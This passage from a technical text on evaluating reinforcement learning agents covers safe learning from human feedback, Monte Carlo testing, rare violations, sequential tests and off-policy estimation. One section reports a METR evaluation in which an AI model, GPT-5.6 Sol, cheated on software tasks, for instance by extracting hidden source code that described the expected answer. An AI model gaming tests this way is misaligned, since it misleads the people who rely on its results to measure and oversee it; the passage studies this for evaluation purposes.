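Whatever the agent does, its record contains only its own actions and identical observations. Every such record has the same probability in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged after any number of steps. The two environments have opposite optimal policies. Always taking the right action gives a value of $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Under any policy, each step after the first earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two values add up to $1 + 9 = 10$ and average 5. The average shortfall is therefore 4.5, and the shortfall is at least 4.5 in at least one environment. Irreversible mistakes don't cause this shortfall, since the agent can move between the good and bad states at any time.

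This problem arises because the reward depends on a difference with no observable consequences. Kosoy solves it by restricting rewards to functions of what the agent could observe if it ran suitable experiments, and she proves that for every such reward some experiment gives an unbiased estimate. Running that experiment may reduce the reward, however. In one of her examples, an agent shapes metal inside a closed box and can open a shutter to look, but doing so ruins the shape.

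Her regret bound covers an agent that sees the state but must discover its reward through experiments whose expected length is bounded. As the effective horizon grows, the bound on average loss per step shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the horizon, rather than the inverse square root that applies when the agent perceives its reward. Ignoring logarithms, a horizon 1,000 times longer reduces the bound by a factor of about 10 instead of 32.

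### Guarantees for learning safely from human feedback

The primal-dual loop can run on human judgments alone. Liu, Kline and Wei use pairwise comparisons to improve the policy and absolute judgments to update the multiplier, and they prove convergence to the constrained optimum if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. Their guarantee allows violations during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that runs during training to satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tests to see which changes help.

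The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe. At each update, it uses absolute judgments to estimate the margin between the policy's harmlessness and the required level, then subtracts a confidence width to be cautious. It then alters the policy in random directions, runs the altered and current policies with the same random draws, and asks evaluators to compare the resulting pairs. It limits the size of the update so that no margin can shrink by more than half. With probability at least $1 - T\delta$, every policy executed over $T$ updates meets the constraints.

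Besides a safe start, the theorem assumes that the evaluators' answers follow known link functions and that small changes to the policy's parameters have small effects on its action probabilities. Near the boundary of the constraints, some change to the policy must also increase all the nearly exhausted margins at once. Reusing the random draws is easy for a language model, but nobody can replay the breakdowns of a real machine. The most doubtful assumption is the known link. If evaluators are more lenient than the link implies and treat runs 0.5 past the threshold as borderline, the algorithm overestimates every margin by 0.5, and adding evaluators with the same bias won't correct this error.

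The amount of feedback needed is also very large. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the leading terms are $\varepsilon^{-6}$ runs and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ human answers, so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many runs and 100 million times as many answers. The constants also matter, because the confidence width grows with the steepness of the log-odds near unanimity. Chen and colleagues' synthetic test used a discount factor of 0.85, up to 2,048 runs per margin estimate, and up to 64 evaluators per query. Even at these maximums, their formula gives a width of more than 1,000 at $\delta = 0.05$, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52. The experiments presumably used much narrower widths than the theorem requires.

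With those settings the algorithm never violated a constraint in the synthetic test, while the primal-dual method of Liu, Kline and Wei did so in about two thirds of its updates. Chen and colleagues also trained eight parameters of a small language model. Their algorithm raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without an estimated violation. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies violated the constraint. These results support the update rule but provide no evidence about human evaluators, because both tests used simulated evaluators that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

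Li, Shu and colleagues use "preference" differently, to mean a list of weights on several objectives, such as output and energy use. Their learner observes noisy numerical rewards and costs. The algorithm needs to know a policy that strictly satisfies every constraint, and that policy's costs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy it executes over $T$ episodes violates a constraint, and its distance from the best safe trade-off shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. A second version explores before anyone chooses the weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without new data. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, the total violation stays below a constant.

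At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses either the known safe policy or a new candidate and follows it to the end. The safety guarantee covers the expected cost over this random choice, so the candidate itself may exceed the budget, as "always fast" does in the mixing policy for the machine.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A recent evaluation of a language model shows how much an estimate can depend on the feedback model. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

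GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
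|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. A confidence interval describes the sampling error under one scoring rule and doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule is right. The interval in the first row ends at 40 hours, well below both other estimates.

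The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore longer than the horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second and shorter than it under the third. If success declines only slowly with task length, the three rules give very different horizons. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

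METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

A time horizon measures task length, and none of the figures is a value in the sense of a Markov decision process. Turning a time horizon into a value would require a distribution of tasks and a reward for each, and comparing that value with a constrained optimum would also require a cost function and a budget. A constrained model could treat cheating as a cost with its own limit, and the evaluator would report the rates of honest success and cheating separately. The evaluator would still have to detect the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and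 task wording can affect how often it occurs.

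## Measuring performance and violations by running the agent

An evaluator who can run the agent doesn't need a model of the environment. The total discounted reward of one episode, called its return, is a random number whose expectation is the policy's value. Monte Carlo evaluation estimates this value by averaging the returns of many independent episodes. The same episodes give the average cost and the share of episodes with a violation. Hidden variables such as the machine's temperature don't bias these estimates, as long as they vary in the test as they will in later use. The method needs many steps, and a model fitted to the same records can sometimes give a more precise estimate.

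### Testing a fixed policy

The evaluator first freezes the policy. If the agent kept learning during the test, the episodes would come from different policies, and their average might not match the performance of any one policy. Each episode needs a start state drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about, since value and cost both depend on the start state. Before the test, the evaluator also writes down the constraint, including what counts as a violation and whether the constraint limits the average cost or the probability of a violation.

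Every episode has to be stopped at some point. Stopping the machine after 100 steps omits a negligible part of its value, at most $0.9^{100}/0.1 \approx 0.0003$. The cutoff matters more in a task that ends only when the agent reaches a goal. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) tested a learning algorithm on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to get out of a valley. The algorithm looked better and more consistent with a cutoff of 200 steps than with one of 10,000, because the short cutoff hid how badly some episodes went.

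The number of episodes depends on how narrow the interval has to be. Suppose 200 independent returns lie between 0 and 10 and have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% half-widths from Hoeffding's inequality and from the normal approximation are

$$10\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} = 0.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.28.$$

Hoeffding's interval needs only independent returns in a known range and a number of episodes fixed in advance. The normal approximation also assumes that the average return is roughly normally distributed and that the sample gives a good estimate of the standard deviation. The evaluator would need 2,400 episodes to reach a half-width of 0.28 with Hoeffding's inequality.

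For bounded returns without extreme outliers, the normal approximation is usually reasonable at 200 episodes. It is less reliable when there are rare, large costs. If one episode in 1,000 ends in a fire with a cost of 500, a test of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no fire, and the normal interval then does not account for fires. Hoeffding's interval does, but with a range of 500 its half-width is 48.

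For the machine under "always fast", the return and the cost each have a standard deviation of 1.20. A typical test of 200 episodes would give a value of 7.53 ± 0.19 and a cost value of 2.47 ± 0.19. These are normal intervals at 97.5% each, so both hold together with about 95% confidence. The policy clearly exceeds the cost budget of 1.5. However, the test takes 20,000 steps, while 1,000 fast steps were enough for the model-based calculation when the breakdown rate was the only unknown.

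A policy that uses its whole budget can't pass such a test reliably. The machine's constrained optimum has a cost value of exactly 1.5, so a valid 95% upper bound falls below 1.5 in at most 5% of tests, regardless of the number of episodes. An operator who wants proof of compliance has to leave a margin. A policy with a cost value of 1.4 has a value 0.12 below the constrained optimum's, and it has an 80% chance of passing with about 700 episodes.

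The episodes must also be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robot tasks, lets a robot do several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts in whatever state the last one left. Treating the jobs as independent would make the interval too narrow, so the paper recommends using whole runs as the unit or modelling the dependence. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands that handle unfamiliar objects, says that the sample size for a claim about new objects is the number of objects, not the number of attempts. It estimates that about 100 attempts give a success rate to within ten percentage points. Comparing two policies takes fewer attempts if both face the same starting conditions, because an unusually easy or hard start then affects both. The paper estimates that detecting a 20-point difference with such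 pairs takes 57 attempts per policy.

### Rare violations

Suppose 300 independent episodes contain no violation. The normal approximation fails here because the sample standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width. If each episode has a violation with probability $v$, the probability of no violations in 300 episodes is $(1-v)^{300}$. This falls to 5% at $v = 0.01$, so the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on $v$ is 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 7%.

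In general, the bound is about $3/n$ after $n$ clean episodes, so an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean episodes to certify a rate below 1 in 10,000. Many acceptable policies would fail this test. A policy with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. An evaluator can instead plan a longer test that tolerates one violation, which takes about 47,400 episodes.

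Even after 300 episodes without a fire, fires could still happen in 1% of episodes. If each fire has a cost of 500, that would add 5 to the expected cost, more than three times the machine's budget.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is for trained agents. One of their simulated humanoids, trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of finding even one fall by random testing would require more episodes than training did. They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never failed in random testing, so the test gave no basis for choosing among them.

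Their alternative is to test more often from starting conditions where failure is likely. The experimenters train a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often, and use it to choose the starts. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for this choice:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F_i$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of start $x$ in normal operation, $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and lead to failure 1% of the time, while the others are safe. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If half of 1,000 test episodes begin with a hard start, about five will fail. Each failure has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so five failures give an estimate of $5 \times 0.02/1000 = 0.0001$, which matches the overall failure rate. Sampling starts from $p(x)$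 would take about 50,000 episodes to produce five failures.

For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. In a driving simulator, it needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. The method only works if the evaluator can choose how episodes start and the final agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier agents failed. If the predictor assigns a very low probability to a new kind of failure, the estimate is still correct on average, but most tests will miss that failure and underestimate the failure rate.

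### Testing until the result passes

A test's 5% error rate holds only if the evaluator runs it once. If a policy is exactly at the limit and the evaluator repeats the test with new episodes until it passes, the chance of passing within ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. If the evaluator instead adds new episodes to the old ones and retests, the error rate rises less, but still substantially. With ten equal batches and an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

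Extending a test after seeing a violation can break its guarantee, even when the extension looks reasonable. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 30,000 episodes without a violation, sees one, and continues to 47,400, the number needed for a test planned from the start to allow one violation. If the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of wrongly certifying the policy rises from 5% to 7.6%.

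In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in simulated robot trials, where a standard fixed-sample test exceeded its permitted error rate when they reran it as results arrived. Their remedy, STEP, fixes a maximum number of trials, divides the permitted error among them, and computes in advance which results justify stopping at each point. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials per policy. Two other policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and STEP correctly reached no decision because the evidence was weak.

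STEP works with success or failure only. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies on any bounded score, with a method that resembles a gambler's running capital. The capital starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it changes to

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big],$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and the old policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The evaluator chooses the stake $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial and stop when it gets there. In their experiments, this saved up to 70% of the trials that fixed-sample methods needed.

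The same idea works for a budget. For the machine, the operator bets on $1.5 - C_n$, where $C_n$ is the cost of episode $n$. The cost can't exceed 9, so a stake of at most $1/7.5$ keeps the capital from becoming negative. Under "always slow", the largest stake brings the capital to 20 after about 35 episodes on average, which establishes with 95% confidence that the policy meets the budget. A fixed-sample Hoeffding test would need about 220 episodes to have an even chance of establishing this. Running the betting test for every possible expected cost, and keeping the values not yet rejected, gives an interval that is valid at any sample size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes betting methods as the state of the art for such intervals.

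### The best of many candidates

Developers often test many policies and report the best one's result. Suppose 20 candidates all have the same true value and each goes through the 200-episode test above. Each average return has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{200} = 0.141$. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported estimate is too high by $1.87 \times 0.141 = 0.26$ on average. That is nearly the half-width of its 95% interval. The interval lies entirely above the true value 40% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

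A budget makes selection riskier. A version of the machine's policy with a true cost of 1.6 has about a 10% chance of averaging below the budget of 1.5 over 200 episodes. If 20 policies with this cost are tested separately, the chance that at least one appears to meet the budget is nearly 90%. Choosing the highest return among the policies that appear to comply then favours those that actually exceed the budget, because exceeding it lets a policy earn more.

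Fresh test episodes solve both problems. The developer picks the winner from the first data set, then runs it for another 200 episodes and reports only the results from those. This adds 5% to the 4,000 episodes already run. But testing the runner-up if the winner fails, even with its own new episodes, brings back the problem of repeated testing.

An evaluator who can't collect new episodes can widen the intervals instead. Allowing each of the 20 intervals an error rate of $0.05/20$ increases the half-width of a normal interval from 0.28 to 0.43, and the winner's interval is valid whichever candidate wins. A full ranking is harder because 20 candidates form 190 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts by dividing the permitted error among the pairs. When the test settles one comparison, that pair's share goes to the undecided comparisons. Evaluators can use simulations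 or intuition to set the initial shares, and a bad guess increases the number of trials but doesn't invalidate the ranking. The method needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other rigorous approaches.

The same bias affects the choice of hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its step size. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the bias grows with the number of settings compared and shrinks with the number of training runs per setting. In its experiments with ten or fewer runs, choosing the best setting separately for each environment produced several times more bias than choosing one setting for all environments.

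### One training run is one observation

All of these intervals describe a particular trained agent, not others trained with the same method. Different random initial weights and experience can lead to a very different policy, so Patterson and colleagues distinguish the agent from the algorithm that produces it. For a claim about the algorithm, each training run counts as one observation, however many test episodes it gets.

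Suppose the values of agents from different training runs have a standard deviation of 1, and returns within each agent's episodes have a standard deviation of 2. Testing one agent for 10,000 episodes estimates that agent's value to within ±0.04, but the standard error for the algorithm's average value is still 1. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each takes a tenth as many episodes and reduces that standard error to 0.32. Training ten agents takes far more computation than training one, which is presumably why researchers so often use few seeds (the numbers that determine each run's random choices).

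With so few observations, the interval also has to allow for a poorly estimated standard deviation. If $s$ is the sample standard deviation across runs, the usual 95% interval, based on Student's t-distribution, is $\pm 2.5s$ for three runs and $\pm 0.72s$ for ten. This interval assumes that results are roughly normally distributed across runs, which is often false. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs produced very poor agents, so a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none.

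In one example, all ten runs went well, and several standard confidence intervals missed the true average. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality contained it, but this method needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm. Bootstrap intervals, which measure how much the average varies when the recorded results are repeatedly resampled, needed 30. About 20 runs were enough for the bootstrap to be reliable on this task, but an algorithm that fails more rarely would need more.

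A common way to reduce the number of runs needed is to drop the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can remove the failures that matter. To describe the variation between agents, they suggest tolerance intervals, which contain a stated share of all agents, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. The width of these intervals doesn't shrink to zero as runs are added. For someone about to deploy a single agent, testing that agent is more direct.

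### Deciding whether a value exceeds a threshold

Often an evaluator only needs to know whether a policy's value is above some threshold, such as the known value of the policy it would replace. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how few samples are needed to decide this with an error probability of at most $\delta$. It assumes that the rewards are known and that the learner has a generative model and samples the state-action pairs in fixed proportions $\omega_{sa}$. Since the learner samples single transitions instead of running episodes, this is a model-based form of testing.

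The difficulty depends on how closely a model with the opposite answer can resemble the true one. If $\tau$ is the number of samples at which a method stops and $P$ is the true transition model, then for every method with the required error probability,

$$\liminf_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{\ln(1/\delta)} \ge \left[\inf_{Q} \sum_{s,a} \omega_{sa}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]^{-1},$$

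where $Q$ ranges over all models that would put the policy on the other side of the threshold.

The same bound can be applied to the machine's cost value instead of the value. Suppose the operator wants to know whether "always fast" exceeds the budget and is uncertain only about its breakdown rate. The true rate is 0.2, and the policy would meet the budget at a rate of 0.108 or less. The divergence between these two rates is 0.0363, so the bound is $27.5 \ln(1/\delta)$, or about 82 samples at $\delta = 0.05$. Testing a policy whose cost is closer to the budget would take more samples. If the cost exactly equals the budget, the divergence is zero and the bound is infinite, a case that Ariu and colleagues exclude.

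A natural stopping rule follows from the bound. After $t$ samples, the learner searches the models that would reverse the answer for the one closest to the observed frequencies, and stops once even this model fits the data badly enough. The search is hard because the set of such models isn't convex. Ariu and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy's value is 0.87 under one model and 0.13 under another, but −0.15 under their average.

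Their method, PTST, instead searches all models within a given distance of the observed frequencies for the one that moves the value furthest towards the threshold. If the value stays on the same side even in this worst case, the learner stops. The set of models is now convex, though the objective isn't. To find the worst model, they construct a "reversed" MDP in which the policy and the environment swap roles. Its states are the original state-action pairs and its actions are choices of the next state, so a policy in the reversed MDP is a transition model of the original one. Gradient methods for improving policies can then search for the worst model.

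PTST provably gives a wrong answer with probability at most $\delta$, for every $\delta$, but its expected number of samples is proven to match the lower bound only in the limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. For the machine, the stopping threshold reduces to $\ln(1/\delta) + 1 + \ln(1+t)$. If the observed breakdown frequency is 0.2, the learner stops after about 264 samples at $\delta = 0.05$, over three times the lower bound. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it stops after about 584 samples, and the lower bound is about 381. The optimality also applies only to the chosen sampling proportions, and a poor choice can waste many samples.

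The experiments used three small MDPs with two, three and five states, as many actions as states, and values of $\delta$ from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-2}$. In every setting, PTST stopped earlier, on average over 30 runs, than a method designed to identify the best policy. Ariu and colleagues adapted that method because they knew of no earlier algorithm for this problem, so the comparison is only modest evidence for PTST. They also replaced the search procedure covered by their proof with a simpler one that has no guarantee. If the simpler search misses the worst model, the learner may stop too early and exceed the permitted error. Even in these small problems, computation grew noticeably with the number of states, so PTST is for now mainly a theoretical benchmark for how few samples a test could need.

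## Estimating performance from another policy's data

A developer often has a log from the policy now in use and a new policy that would be risky to run untested. Off-policy evaluation uses data from the old policy (the "logging policy") to estimate the value and cost value of the new one (the "target policy"). Suppose an operator has run the machine fast in half of its working steps and wants to evaluate the constrained optimum, which runs fast with probability 0.386. The average return and cost in the log converge to 6.64 and 1.70, the value and cost value of the logging policy. The target policy has a value of 6.41 and a cost value of 1.5, so the operator has to correct for the difference between the policies.

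### Weighting logged runs

Under a policy $\pi$, a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps has probability

$$\Pr(\tau \mid \pi) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the logging policy $\pi_b$ cancels the start probability and every transition probability, because both policies act in the same environment. Only the action probabilities remain:

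$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Importance sampling multiplies the return $G(\tau)$ of each logged run by this weight and averages the results. The average is unbiased because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho\, G] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)}\,G(\tau) = V^\pi.$$

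The same weights can be used to estimate the cost value by replacing $G$ with the total cost of each run. The evaluator needs to know the logging policy's action probabilities but not the dynamics. The logging policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take.

The reward at step $t$ can't depend on later actions, so its weight can leave them out. Given the run so far, the next ratio has an average of $\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s) = 1$, and dropping it leaves the expectation unchanged. Per-step importance sampling therefore uses

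$$\widehat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \rho_t^i\, r_t^i, \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

### The horizon problem

Suppose the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions and the target policy is deterministic. A ten-step run matches the target policy's choices with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A matching run has a weight of 1,024, and all others have a weight of zero. With 1,000 logged runs, there is a 38% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero regardless of the target policy's value. If exactly one matches, the estimate is roughly that run's return. At 20 steps, only about one run in a million matches.

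Per-step weights help because early rewards need fewer matching actions. If the target policy earns a reward of 1 at each of the ten steps, reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 102,000 runs with whole-run weights and about 6,000 with per-step weights. Ten runs of the target policy itself would be more informative than either of these datasets.

The problem is milder if the policies are similar. For the machine, the ratio is 0.77 for a fast step and 1.23 for a slow one, but a whole-run estimate over 100 steps still has a variance of roughly 3,000 per run. Per-step weights reduce the variance to 11.3, compared with 0.71 when the runs come from the target policy itself. If the target is "always slow", the ratio is 0 for a fast step and 2 for a slow one, and the variance of the per-step terms grows by about 57% with each further step despite the discount.

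Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest observed returns. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) point out in *Bootstrapping with Models* that this biases the estimate. With one run, the weight cancels, leaving an estimate of the logging policy's value, which moves towards the target policy's value only as runs accumulate. With little data, the method therefore overestimates the value of a target policy that is worse than the logging policy, and underestimates its cost if the logging policy has a lower cost.

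### Adding a model

A model can take over much of the work from the weights. The idea is easiest to see with a single decision per run, in the form that Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use:

$$\widehat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat r(s_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i, a_i)\big)\right]$$

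Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the model's predicted reward and $\hat r(s,\pi)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. If the model overestimates the reward of every action by 0.2, the residuals average −0.2 and cancel the error. If the model is right, the residuals average zero even when the weights are wrong. An estimator with both properties is called "doubly robust".

For longer runs, with estimated values $\hat v(s)$ and $\hat q(s,a)$ of the target policy and $\rho_{-1} = 1$, it becomes

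$$\widehat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\Big[\rho_{t-1}^i\, \hat v(s_t^i) + \rho_t^i\big(r_t^i - \hat q(s_t^i, a_t^i)\big)\Big].$$

The weights now multiply only the model's errors and the environment's randomness. For the machine, an accurate model reduces the variance per run from 11.3 to 0.74, almost as low as for runs of the target policy. A bad model leaves the estimate unbiased but can increase its variance.

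Xiang and colleagues exploit this tolerance for bad models. They ask experts or language models what an action that the log rarely contains would have earned, and use the answers only in $\hat r$. With $n$ logged rewards of variance $\sigma^2$ for some pair, and answers with bias $\beta$ and extra variance $\Delta$, the first answer doesn't increase that pair's contribution to the error if

$$\beta^2 \le (1 - \pi_b(a \mid s))\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right).$$

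For four logged rewards with variance 1, a logging probability of 0.1 and $\Delta = 0.5$, a bias of up to 0.82 is acceptable. Using the method to spend a fixed budget reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinical problem and by 11% in an education problem with answers from language models. The method covers only single decisions, and the logging policy must still sometimes take the action.

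The plug-in estimator relies on the model entirely. It works backwards from the last step and averages what followed each logged pair:

$$\widehat Q_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{N_h(s,a)} \sum_{i:\,(s_h^i, a_h^i) = (s,a)} \big(r_h^i + \widehat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)\big), \qquad \widehat V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \widehat Q_h(s,a)$$

With a table of states this gives the same result as solving the Bellman equation in the model made of counts. It is also equivalent to fitted Q-evaluation, which in large problems replaces the average with a regression. It doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give its variance for large $n$ as $1/n$ times

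$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{d_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)}{d_h^{\pi_b}(s_h,a_h)}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}\big(r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big)\right],$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is at that pair at step $h$. This contains ratios of visits instead of products of action ratios. In the ten-step example, the ratio is only 2 at every step if the actions don't affect the next state. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the ratio at the last step is 1,024 again, and the model has no advantage.

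The machine has only two states, so its runs constantly visit the same ones and the plug-in estimator does well. The following standard errors are for 100 runs of 100 steps each.

| Data and estimator | Standard error of the value |
|---|---|
| Logged runs, whole-run weights | about 5.5 |
| Logged runs, per-step weights | 0.34 |
| Logged runs, doubly robust with an accurate model | 0.086 |
| Logged runs, plug-in | 0.034 |
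| New runs of the target policy, plain average | 0.084 |

The plug-in estimate from another policy's log is more precise here than the average return of 100 new runs. It uses all 100 steps of each run to estimate the same few probabilities, whereas the later steps barely affect a run's return because of discounting.

That precision depends on the logged state being complete. In the earlier example of a machine that breaks more often when hot, the plug-in estimator gives wrong estimates if the log omits temperatures, however long the log is. Importance sampling still works, because the dynamics cancel even without the Markov property. The cancellation requires only that the weights use the logging policy's actual action probabilities.

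### Ratios of visits

Density-ratio estimators apply the idea of comparing visits directly. They give each logged step the weight $d^\pi(s,a)/d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$, the target policy's share of discounted visits to the pair divided by the pair's share of the log. The half-fast log consists of about 40% fast, 40% slow and 20% broken steps. For the target policy, the discounted shares are 32.8%, 52.2% and 15%, so the ratios are 0.82, 1.31 and 0.75. Weighting the rewards and costs by these ratios and multiplying by the effective horizon gives

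$$10\,(0.4 \times 0.82 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1.31 \times 0.6) = 6.4, \qquad 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 1.5.$$

The operator doesn't know the target policy's shares in advance, but those shares must satisfy the linear programme's flow equations, in which visits to a state equal starts plus discounted arrivals. The logged transitions show where visits from each pair lead. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) searches for ratios that balance these equations on average over the log. The method doesn't require knowledge of the logging policy, and the log may come from several policies. In large problems the search covers only a chosen class of functions, and the estimate is biased if that class can't represent the solution.

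| Estimator | Logging probabilities | Markov state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Required | Not required | Variance that grows with run length |
| Doubly robust | Required | Not required if the weights are right | High variance if the model is poor |
| Plug-in (fitted Q) | Not required | Required | Bias from a wrong model |
| Density ratio | Not required | Required | Bias from a poor class of functions |

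### A lower bound from weighted returns

An evaluator deciding whether to approve a policy needs a bound as well as an estimate. Weighted returns are independent, and they are never negative if the returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the usual inequalities apply. However, the wide range of weighted returns can make the bounds loose. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports an average weighted return of 0.191 over 100,000 runs of a simplified Mountain Car task. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −130,000.

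Their solution is to cut off the tail. Let $X_i$ be the weighted returns and $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for some threshold $c$. Truncation can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is also one for $X$, and $Y$ has a range of only $c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V^\pi \ge \overline Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\,V_n(Y)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $V_n(Y)$ is the sample variance. A high $c$ enlarges the last term and a low $c$ removes too much of the mean. The threshold must not depend on the data in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on one twentieth of the runs and compute the bound on the rest. In Mountain Car the best threshold was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

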